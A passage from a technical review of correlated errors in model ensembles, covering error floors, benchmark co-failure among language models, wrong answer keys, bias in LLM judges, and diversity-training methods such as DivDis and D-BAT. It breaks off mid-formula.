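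Changing one factor shows whether it matters in a particular setting, but can miss effects that appear only when two factors change together. Changing several factors at once can reveal these effects, but not which changes caused them. A finding of no difference applies only to the change tested. For example, finding no difference between two convolutional networks with slightly different layers is little evidence about architecture in general.

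### Estimating each group's floor

Plotting error against ensemble size shows what more members of the same kind could achieve. For squared error and simple averaging, the average error over all subsets of M members follows a straight line when plotted against 1/M:

error = floor + V/M,

where V is the variance among the members' predictions, averaged over inputs. Suppose single members have an average error of 0.20 and pairs have 0.16. Going from one member to two removes V/2 = 0.04, so V is 0.08 and the floor is 0.12. Ten members would reach 0.128, and no number of further members from that group would bring the expected error below 0.12.

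Each group gets its own line. If models with different architectures have an error floor of 0.09 and reseeded models have one of 0.12, adding seeds can't make up for the lack of architectural variety. The mixed group's floor should also be compared with that of the best single recipe, which may be lower still. The floor includes label noise and any effect of a shared training set, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one factor.

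Voting has no such simple line. Chen gives a formula from earlier work that applies if one common factor causes all the correlation between members. With an error rate of α for each member and a correlation of ρ between their hidden scores, the error of a very large ensemble is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 0.12. The true floor may be higher if some questions defeat every model, which this formula leaves out, so it is safer to measure the vote's error at several sizes.

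For members trained with the same recipe but different seeds, the expected co-failure rate is E[θ^M]. As M grows, this rate falls towards the share of inputs on which θ is exactly 1, but those inputs can't be identified from a small experiment. If θ is 0.9 for an input, ten seeds will all fail on it 35 per cent of the time. A co-failure curve that looks flat after ten members may therefore still be falling slowly.

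### Testing a named assumption

A lower error floor shows that changing the recipe helped, but not which assumption had caused the errors. A more direct test uses data that violates one specific assumption. For example, researchers who suspect that a classifier relies on highways to recognise cars can test it on photographs of cars in fields.

The test also needs ordinary inputs as a control. Suppose models trained with the original recipe, whatever their seed, miss 90 per cent of cars photographed in fields and 5 per cent of those on highways. Models trained on a balanced mix of backgrounds miss 10 per cent in fields and 6 per cent on highways. Better training in general could not easily explain the improvement in fields, because the balanced recipe was no better on highways.

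Other differences between the photographs can still interfere. For example, cars in fields might tend to be further from the camera. Pasting the same car onto both backgrounds removes that difference, though the editing may leave traces that affect the models. This kind of test also checks only assumptions that somebody has thought of, and a 90 per cent failure rate on chosen photographs doesn't measure how often such photographs turn up in use.

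### Reading the items that everyone misses

The items that all members miss can suggest assumptions nobody had listed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 problems with up to ten options each, and found 160 problems that every model got wrong. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options, and if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23 per cent would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied from problem to problem, spread fairly evenly between that level and 100 per cent. On one problem all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

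Strong agreement on a "wrong" answer is a reason to check the answer key before looking for a shared assumption. Even a few wrong keys can make models' errors appear to overlap much more than they do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, so two models that answer them correctly are both marked wrong. On the other 980 items, the models err independently 5 per cent of the time. Each has a recorded error rate of 6.9 per cent, and they appear to fail together on about 22 items, where independence predicts about 5. Their error consistency is 0.28, although they share no flaw. The distortion grows as models improve, because wrong keys account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

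Items that most members get wrong but one gets right are also worth examining. Bugaud calls a question "misleading" if the best model is right and the vote is wrong. In one test of picture understanding, 2.5 per cent of the questions were misleading, compared with 1.1 per cent that no model got right. At least one model appears able to solve a misleading question, although a single correct answer may be a lucky guess.

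Multiple-choice options distort the figures in two opposite ways. A tempting wrong option leads models to the same answer even if their reasons differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The models may share an error about the law, or most questions may have had only one plausible wrong option. Guessing has the opposite effect, making it rarer for all the models to be wrong. Ten models that guess independently and at random among four options will all miss a question only 5.6 per cent of the time.

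Chen removed the options from 79 graduate-level science questions to see the effect of guessing. In multiple-choice form, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but all the models got 10 of the 79 (12.7 per cent) wrong when they had to write their own answers. The multiple-choice figure came from 52 models and the free-response figure from only 18, so pool size may explain part of the change. Average accuracy for the models and questions common to both versions also fell, from 66 to 51 per cent, which pool size cannot explain.

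Free-form answers are harder to mark. Chen used a panel of five language models as judges, with the majority deciding. β would have been 3.8 per cent if one favourable judge had been enough, and 24.1 per cent if all five had needed to agree. An earlier, simple marking program in the same study looked for the first letter of an answer, and gave an accuracy for one wordy model that was off by 26 percentage points. Anyone reporting a β based on a few items should therefore read those items and also mark them under a second rule.

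Test contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, can make models look more similar or more diverse than they are. Suppose two models would err independently on 20 per cent of 1,000 questions. If both have memorised the same 500 answers, all their errors fall among the other 500, and error consistency rises from 0 to 0.11. If each has memorised a different half, they never fail on the same question, and error consistency falls to −0.11. Questions avoid this problem if they appeared after the training data of every model being compared. Chen included competition problems from 2024 and 2025 partly for this reason, but they were new only to the older models.

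### A baseline from models outside the pair

CAPA's chance level assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. Tieman and Markou replaced this assumption with an estimate from other models. They collected five answers to each question from each of 38 language models, so every pair of models provides up to 25 pairs of answers per question. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, their measure, W, is the share in which both models chose the same wrong answer. Unlike CAPA, W excludes pairs in which both answers are right.

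To estimate how tempting a question's wrong answers are, they look only at the models outside the pair. If those models gave N wrong answers, of which n(a) were answer a, the probability that two of them drawn at random match is

h = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

If eight of ten wrong answers are option B and two are option C, then h = (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/90 = 0.64, compared with 1/3 for three equally tempting wrong options. Leaving out the pair being judged keeps its own agreement from raising the baseline.

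The value of h is then averaged over the questions on which both models in the pair gave a wrong answer at least once. Calling this average h̄, and the pair's overall error rates p₁ and p₂, the expected level is

W_exp = h̄ × p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

If the two models' errors are independent, the fraction is the probability that both are wrong given that at least one is. The corrected score is (W − W_exp)/(1 − W_exp).

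In the example with 120 shared errors and 90 matching wrong answers, at least one model is wrong on 280 items, so W = 90/280 = 0.32. With h̄ = 0.64, the expected level is 0.07 and the corrected score is 0.27. Assuming three equally likely wrong options would have given 0.30. The difference also seems modest in practice, as the rank correlations between the corrected score and CAPA across pairs of models ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

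This baseline corrects for tempting wrong answers but not fully for hard questions. Its h̄ comes from the outside models, but its estimate of how often both models fail depends only on p₁ and p₂, which are averages over all questions. Suppose two seeds each fail with probability 0.5 on the hardest tenth of questions and 0.01 on the rest, and each question has only one plausible wrong answer. Even if the seeds fail independently on each question, their corrected score would be about 0.25.

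One remedy is to group the questions by difficulty, measured by how many outside models fail on them, and compare the pair only within each group. In the two-seed example, perfect grouping would remove the whole excess. Goel and colleagues ran a simpler check and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty did not explain why more capable models made more similar mistakes.

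Using outside models can also remove too much. If every model in the pool learned the same falsehood from the web, the outside models will give the same wrong answer as the pair. The shared error then looks like the effect of a tempting option or a hard question, and the correction subtracts it. When a score is near zero, the two models share no more errors than expected from the pool, but all the models in the pool may still have the same blind spots.

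### Why a blind spot needs an outside solver

To find an error that the whole pool shares, evaluators need a solver that doesn't make the assumption they suspect is causing it. This could be a person, a calculator, a database containing a fact the members lack, or a model trained on other data. If this solver succeeds where every member fails, the problem's difficulty alone doesn't explain their failure. A solver that shares the assumption and also fails adds almost no information.

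A single success is weak evidence, since a guesser gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The solver should succeed on many questions of the same kind, or give an answer that others can verify without trusting the solver. This might be a proof for a mathematical problem, or an original document for a disputed fact.

The six brain-scan classifiers described earlier all misclassified the same 52 images. If radiologists who had not seen the labels agreed on the right diagnosis for most of these images, and a later biopsy or follow-up scan confirmed it, the classifiers would share a real blind spot. That would not show which shared assumption caused it, because radiologists differ from neural networks in almost every respect. To find the cause, researchers would need a model that differs from the six in one ingredient, performs about as well on the other scans, and classifies these 52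 correctly.

If the radiologists failed too, the images might be unreadable, or they might contain a sign that neither the radiologists nor the networks have learned to use.

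## How often current language models fail together

Language models often give the same wrong answers, even when different companies built them. It is less certain how much of this overlap comes from shared flaws, because hard questions, tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key also make models fail together. Researchers correct for these causes to different degrees, so a higher figure in one study does not necessarily mean more shared error than a lower figure in another.

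### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares models on two public leaderboards that use versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, while Stanford's HELM also covers commercial ones. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

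| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance. The chance levels differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and all HELM questions have four. The excess over chance was 0.34 of its largest possible value on Hugging Face and 0.40 on HELM, so the two results are closer than they look.

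These chance levels are correct only if all wrong options are equally attractive. If one of the three wrong options on every HELM question attracted 70 per cent of wrong answers and the others 15 per cent each, two models choosing independently would agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 0.535 of the time when both were wrong, not far below the observed 0.60. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that their measure ignores this.

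Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more reliable than they are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. Accuracy ranged from 58 to 90.5 per cent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. When the models wrote their own answers to other questions, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The overlap in models' errors on multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to the overlap in written legal advice, where models can be wrong in many more ways.

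On the HELM leaderboard, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,000 questions, or 22 per cent of the total, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Such close agreement is hard to explain by tempting wrong options alone. The researchers know of no public statement that connects the two models. The models may share an origin, or the leaderboard's records may contain a mistake.

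A regression on all the pairs estimated how much each shared property adds to agreement while the others stay fixed.

| Property of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 |

On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40 per cent of the questions both got wrong. For two models that shared both company and architecture, the figure was about 54 per cent. About two thirds of the agreement above chance thus remained when company and architecture differed. Models of similar size also agreed more. All the properties together explained 34 per cent of the variation in agreement between pairs on Hugging Face and 61 per cent on HELM.

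The regression's estimates are less precise than they appear, because it treats 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models as independent observations when the pairs are drawn from only 349 models. Many of those models are fine-tuned versions of other developers' base models, so two models with the same architecture may also come from the same checkpoint.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and the extra correlation between models from the same company (0.02) was not statistically significant. However, the errors were measured against the same human ratings, so any quirk in those ratings affects both models' errors and raises the correlation.

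In a simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate. It does show that an applicant whom one model rejects is much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the firms ranked applicants independently.

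### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found the same link with accuracy using CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Agreement rose with accuracy in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and on most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

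Lower confidence does not fully explain why weaker models seem less alike. It does lower their CAPA, but similarity also rose with capability when Goel and colleagues counted only the option each model chose.

Faulty answer keys could produce a similar trend, because they distort the results more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models err independently, choosing at random among the three options that are actually wrong. If each model gives the true answer to 60 per cent of the questions, the two agree on about 36 per cent of the questions on which both are marked wrong. If each gives the true answer to 90 per cent, they agree on about 73 per cent.

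Questions with wrong answer keys should be among those that the fewest models "get right". Similarity was only slightly higher in that group, which is some evidence that wrong keys are not the main cause. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for this training.

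Neither the leaderboard comparison nor the study by Goel and colleagues includes models released after mid-2025, so neither can show whether errors continued to converge among the much more accurate models of 2026.

Goel and colleagues also compared Mamba, the state-space architecture, with transformers on a small scale. They used Falcon3 Mamba and the Falcon3 transformer, which come from the same developer and have about 7 billion parameters each, along with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size.

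| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models support this, since Falcon3's Mamba and transformer models were more alike than transformers from different developers. Among the instruction-tuned models, however, they were less alike. In every comparison, Mamba was also less than half as similar to Llama or Mistral as the Falcon3 transformer was, so architecture could still have a sizeable effect. The data can't separate that effect from differences in training, because they include only one base and one instruction-tuned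 Mamba model.

### Questions that every model misses

Chen measured the co-failure rate β for a much newer group of 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study is a June 2026 preprint by a single author at the company KAIKAKU. In the mathematics and programming tests, the models had to write their own answers or code, which software checked.

| Test | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | β (95% interval) |
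|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Contest programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) |

If errors were independent, all 67 models would miss the same question only about once in 10²⁰ questions, even if each model were wrong half the time. A more demanding baseline predicts β from how often pairs of models fail together. For MATH-500, Chen's two versions of this baseline predicted 2.1 and 2.3 per cent, less than half the observed rate.

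The gap is about ten problems, since a rate of 2.1 per cent would mean 7 joint failures instead of 17. Wrong answer keys or correct answers in an unexpected format could account for some of them. A similar gap appeared on the harder mathematics and in programming, so a fault in one answer key is less likely to explain the whole pattern, although the programming result depends on only five problems.

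The best model missed about 54 of the 330 MATH-500 problems. At least one other model solved 37 of those, and every model in the pool missed the rest, about a third.

Bugaud found a participation ratio of 2.86 for 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, using 20,001 questions from the VQAv2 test. The ratio was between 2.5 and 3.6 on two other picture tests. The models came from eight families and included Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, but not the largest commercial systems.

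Most of this correlation could come from differences in difficulty, since all 17 models answered about 42 per cent of the VQAv2 questions correctly. VQAv2 also scores answers against those of ten people, so a question on which people disagree lowers every model's score. The participation ratio measures how little extra information these models provided on this test but does not identify a shared flaw.

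### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future avoid some problems of exam questions because their answers come from later events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

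The events had already happened, so the models might have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 27 per cent of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

A more serious problem is that the same outcome enters every model's error, as the same observed weather enters the errors of two climate models. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters work from separate evidence. Each gives a probability of either 75 or 25 per cent and is on the correct side of 50 per cent three times in four, independently of the other. Their errors (forecast minus outcome) average −0.375 when the event happens and +0.375 when it does not, so the covariance is 0.375² = 0.141. The variance of each error is 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.141/0.1875 = 0.75.

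These two forecasters share no mistakes, yet their errors are about as correlated as those of Spiro's models. They are also about as accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.1875, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore little evidence that the three models act as one forecaster, and the lower human range from earlier research is not a fair comparison. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the correlation that appears even without shared mistakes.

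All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Such a constant bias does not affect a correlation, but it would remain after averaging the forecasts. Newer models may behave differently, since all three date from 2024 or earlier.

### Repeated answers from one model

The studies described so far compare different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, also asked each model the same questions hundreds of times, which let them distinguish what a model's answers have in common from what varies by chance. They collected 2.51 million answers from fifteen open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the amount of coffee people drink at a conference.

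Errors in these estimates can span many powers of ten, so Fortuna and Bertalanič measured them on a logarithmic scale. An answer ten times too high has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. They split the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is the extra error shared by its answers to question j, and uⱼₖ is the remainder for a single answer. If the true value is 1,000 and a model's answers cluster around 100,000, then μ + cⱼ is 2. An answer of 200,000 has a remainder of about 0.3.

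The remainders in answers to the same question were almost independent, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.03 across the 15 models. The shared part cⱼ accounted for about 91 per cent of the variance in error for the median model. Averaging 30 answers cancels most of the remainder but leaves μ + cⱼ, so it reduced the typical error by only 1.7 per cent. If each model's answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

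This is the pattern that the difficulty function predicts, although the shared part may include errors that retraining with a new seed would change.

Different models shared less of their error, but they still shared much of it. The next table gives the correlation between the errors of two single answers across all questions in a test.

| Test | Questions | Two answers from one model | Answers from two models |
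|---|---|---|---|
| Main set of Fermi problems | 529 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Science Olympiad problems | 500 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Counting objects in containers | 15 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

By the earlier formula for the effective number of members, 30 answers from one model, with a correlation of 0.91, are equivalent to 1.10 uncorrelated answers. Answers from 30 different models, with a correlation of 0.59, would be equivalent to only 1.65.

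All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones, which accounts for part of the overlap. This tendency explained only 17 per cent of the variance in cⱼ for the median model. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of this. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions, and leaving them out changed the models' average error per question by about 5 per cent. The remaining overlap could come from similar training text or from the way the questions were written, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

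Even the wording of a prompt can act as a shared assumption. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, some runs used an older set of instructions and others a revised one. When they ignored this difference, the remainders within a group appeared to have a correlation of up to 0.65. That correlation disappeared when they compared answers only within the same run.

Making the answers more varied did not make the group more accurate. Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters each answer. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers of four models about four times as spread out, but changed the error of a team of ten by at most about 1 per cent. Letting five copies of a model read and revise one another's answers cut their disagreement by 93 per cent but did not change their shared error. Copies that revised their answers alone improved just as much. A software fault had shown some copies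 the wrong numbers, but excluding those teams did not change the main result.

These results come from 15 fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them below 15 billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič also turned off the modes in which models reason at length before answering. Leading commercial models might have smaller shared errors, or a different balance between shared error and the rest.

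### Whether models of one family are more alike

The studies disagree on whether models from the same family share more errors than other models do. Three found that they do, by widely varying amounts.

| Study and test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, questions about pictures | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The table shows average correlations between models' scores or errors. In the leaderboard regression, models from the same company also agreed more, by 0.066 on Hugging Face and 0.022 on HELM. Fortuna and Bertalanič, however, could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs.

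Much of the conflict may come from how the studies define a family. Of Bugaud's 15 same-family pairs, ten are among five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and three of those versions are fine-tuned copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Another pair is a single model, Molmo2, with two different prompts. The high correlation between models that share a checkpoint is unsurprising. Chen compared 15 separately released models from nine developers and found a much smaller difference.

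The leaderboard study provides the strongest evidence for a family effect because it has by far the most pairs and takes accuracy into account. Fortuna and Bertalanič had only 105 pairs, few of them from the same family, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on HELM. Their result is not compatible with a large effect across all families.

On balance, fine-tuned copies of one model share many more errors than unrelated models do, while separately trained models from one company probably share only slightly more. Choosing models from different companies is still sensible because it avoids unknowingly using copies of the same model. But it removes only a small part of the shared errors, since models from different families still overlapped heavily in all these studies.

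### Model judges favour similar models

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. Shared errors bias the grading, because the grading model tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

The leaderboard data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* show how this works. The researchers replaced the answer key with a judge model's own answers and marked the other models against it. A model gains credit when it gives the same wrong answer as the judge and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong. Hence

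measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of matching wrong answers − share that only the model gets right.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of questions and a weaker model on 60 per cent. Both are wrong on 15 per cent, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 per cent. The weaker model is right and the judge wrong on another 5 per cent, so the judge overstates the weaker model's accuracy by 4 points. Now suppose a stronger model is right on 90 per cent, both it and the judge are wrong on 7 per cent, and they give the same wrong answer on 4 per cent. The stronger model is right and the judge wrong on 13 per cent, so the judge understates the stronger model's accuracy by 9 points.

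When language models judged other models, they tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and to underrate more accurate ones. A judge can therefore make a weak model and a strong one look closer in accuracy than they are.

Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of judging. Nine judge models marked up to 39 models' written answers to about 8,700 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent.

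The bias extended beyond a judge's own model family. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble the judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

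These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that to prove a causal effect, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. The judges were open-weight models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters. Newer judges may make fewer mistakes, but a judge may not be independent of the model it marks, even if they come from different companies. Evaluators could measure how far a judge favours some models over others by checking a sample of its marks for each model against trusted answers.

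Differences between models can also help in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when its errors had less in common with the smaller model's. The link was weaker, but still significant, after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

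They then looked at questions that the smaller, less capable model got right but the larger one would have missed even after training on correct labels. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model answered 42 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with about 12 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The smaller model had therefore passed on knowledge that the larger one lacked.

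## Building ensembles whose members differ in structure

Removing an error that every member makes requires changing the assumption that causes it. Members can differ in their data, inputs, objectives or architectures, and some can involve no training. Builders can also keep most of the setup the same and add a training penalty that encourages the members to differ. A member built differently is often weaker than the existing ones, so the gain depends on how the ensemble combines their answers.

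| Method | Assumption that it changes | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separately collected data | One dataset represents the world | Errors from common sources or labelling rules |
| Another type of input | One sensor or format carries enough information | Errors in common labels |
| Another objective | One measure of error rewards the right features | Gaps in common data |
| Another architecture | One form of function suits the task | Gaps, misleading cues and wrong labels in common data |
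| Disagreement on unlabelled data | The easiest cue is the right one | Cues that no member finds |
| Penalty on using the same features | The easiest cue is the right one | Features that a common part of the network discards |
| Rules, proof checkers, measurements | Learning from examples is reliable | Errors in the rules, the instrument or the problem statement |

### New data, inputs and architectures

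The two image models that reached 83.4 per cent together were trained on separately collected data, although their training objectives also differed. Dividing one dataset at random would not have the same effect. If 95 per cent of the cars in a dataset are on highways, about 95 per cent of the cars in each half will be too.

A builder with two datasets could also pool them and train every member on both. If one dataset contains many cars in fields, pooling may stop every member from relying on highways to recognize cars, which is better than having one member that recognizes the cars in fields. Separate training makes more sense when the datasets' owners cannot share them, as with some hospital records, or when the builder wants to use disagreement between members as a warning.

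One type of input can supply information that another lacks. For example, fog hides a car from a camera much more than from a radar, but a radar cannot detect the markings on a road sign.

Mixing architectures is usually cheaper, because the builder can reuse the data and labels, though this also keeps most of their errors.

### Members without training

Rule systems, proof checkers and direct measurements don't use training data, so they can't pick up misleading patterns from it. For example, if a model reads the amounts on scanned invoices, a rule can check that the items add up to the total. The rule catches a single misread digit because the sum no longer matches, but it misses the error if the model reads the wrong invoice, since those items also add up to their total.

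A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. Its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. The weak point is translating the problem into formal language, since a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass. If one language model translates the problem and writes the proof, a misreading of the problem affects both. Software tests can miss errors because they cover only some inputs. Most of Knight and Leveson's student programs passed their tests but failed later.

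Measurements depend on instruments rather than training examples. For example, a biopsy examines tissue directly, so it can reveal an error that every image classifier makes, although the needle can miss the tumour.

These members often cover only some inputs, and their value depends on which ones. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of all inputs, and a rule covers 30 per cent of all inputs with 99 per cent accuracy. If the model is equally accurate on covered and uncovered inputs, using the rule where it applies raises overall accuracy to 92.7 per cent. If the model is already 99 per cent accurate on the inputs the rule covers, overall accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

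### Training members to disagree on unlabelled data

Sometimes two cues predict the labels equally well in the only labelled dataset available. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that tries to learn both cues and then choose between them.

Suppose every car in the labelled photographs is on a highway and every van is in a field. DivDis also needs unlabelled photographs that include cars in fields and vans on highways. It uses one network with a common body and, in most of the experiments, two output sections called heads. Training repeats the following steps:

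1. Draw a batch of labelled photographs and a batch of unlabelled ones.
2. Calculate each head's cross-entropy on the labelled batch.
3. On the unlabelled batch, calculate the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
4. Calculate how far each head's share of "car" answers is from an expected share, such as the share in the labelled data. This optional term stops a head from calling every unlabelled photograph a car.
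5. Add the three quantities, each with its own weight, and adjust the parameters to reduce the sum.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree on them. A person labels the top-ranked photographs, usually 16, and DivDis keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them.

Step 3 uses mutual information because two heads can disagree on everything while relying on the same cue. One head could simply reverse the other's answers. Let p(a, b) be the share of unlabelled photographs to which the heads give answers a and b. The mutual information is

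I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

If each head labels half the photographs "car", their mutual information I is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when they agree on exactly half the photographs, as a car detector and a highway detector would if photographs with only a car, only a highway, both, or neither were equally common.

In one test, every waterbird in the labelled photographs appeared over water and every land bird over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ensemble of two independently trained networks. Choosing the better of two such networks gave only 36.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from how DivDis trained the heads. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis reached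 90.4 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images.

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Agree to Disagree*, trains complete networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second also learns the labels, but it incurs a penalty on each unlabelled input:

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for "car", and the expression in brackets is the probability that answers sampled from the two networks would differ. If the first network gives 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second also gives 0.9 and 0.11 when the second gives 0.

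On the tumour images, the better D-BAT network was 93.1 per cent accurate when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital and 88.8 per cent accurate when they came from another hospital. Ordinary training gave 80.3 per cent. On pictures of everyday objects in several styles, D-BAT made almost no difference (51.1 per cent compared with 50.4).

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when the labelled and unlabelled images are too easy to tell apart. The second network can then use the highway cue on labelled images and reverse it on unlabelled ones, without learning what a car looks like.

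Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that D-BAT and DivDis work best with different unlabelled data. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every input, so it works best when the misleading cue is always wrong in that data, while DivDis rewards independent predictions and works best when the cue is right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data differed from what suited the method.

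Requiring members to disagree also does not specify which disagreements are useful. For example, three members given two unlabelled photographs, one of a car and then one of a van, could label them car–car, van–van and van–car. Any two members agree on at most one photograph, yet none labels more than one correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this, which means that the members must also be biased towards the right kind of solution. That bias has to come from their architecture and pretraining.

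In experiments by Benoit and colleagues, using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. Training more members did not make up the difference. On the bird photographs, D-BAT's best member scored 57.1 per cent whether the ensemble had two members or five. The best architecture also changed with the unlabelled images. A simple fully connected network reached 89 per cent with one set and 55 per cent with another, while a ResNet-18 reached 57 and 77 per cent. The researchers therefore suggest giving each member its own architecture and pretraining while still training the members to disagree.

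### Penalising the use of the same features

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, push members apart without unlabelled data. Their method uses each member's input gradient, a list of how much its top score would change if each input feature changed slightly. The training objective is

sum of the members' ordinary losses + λ × sum of ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ,

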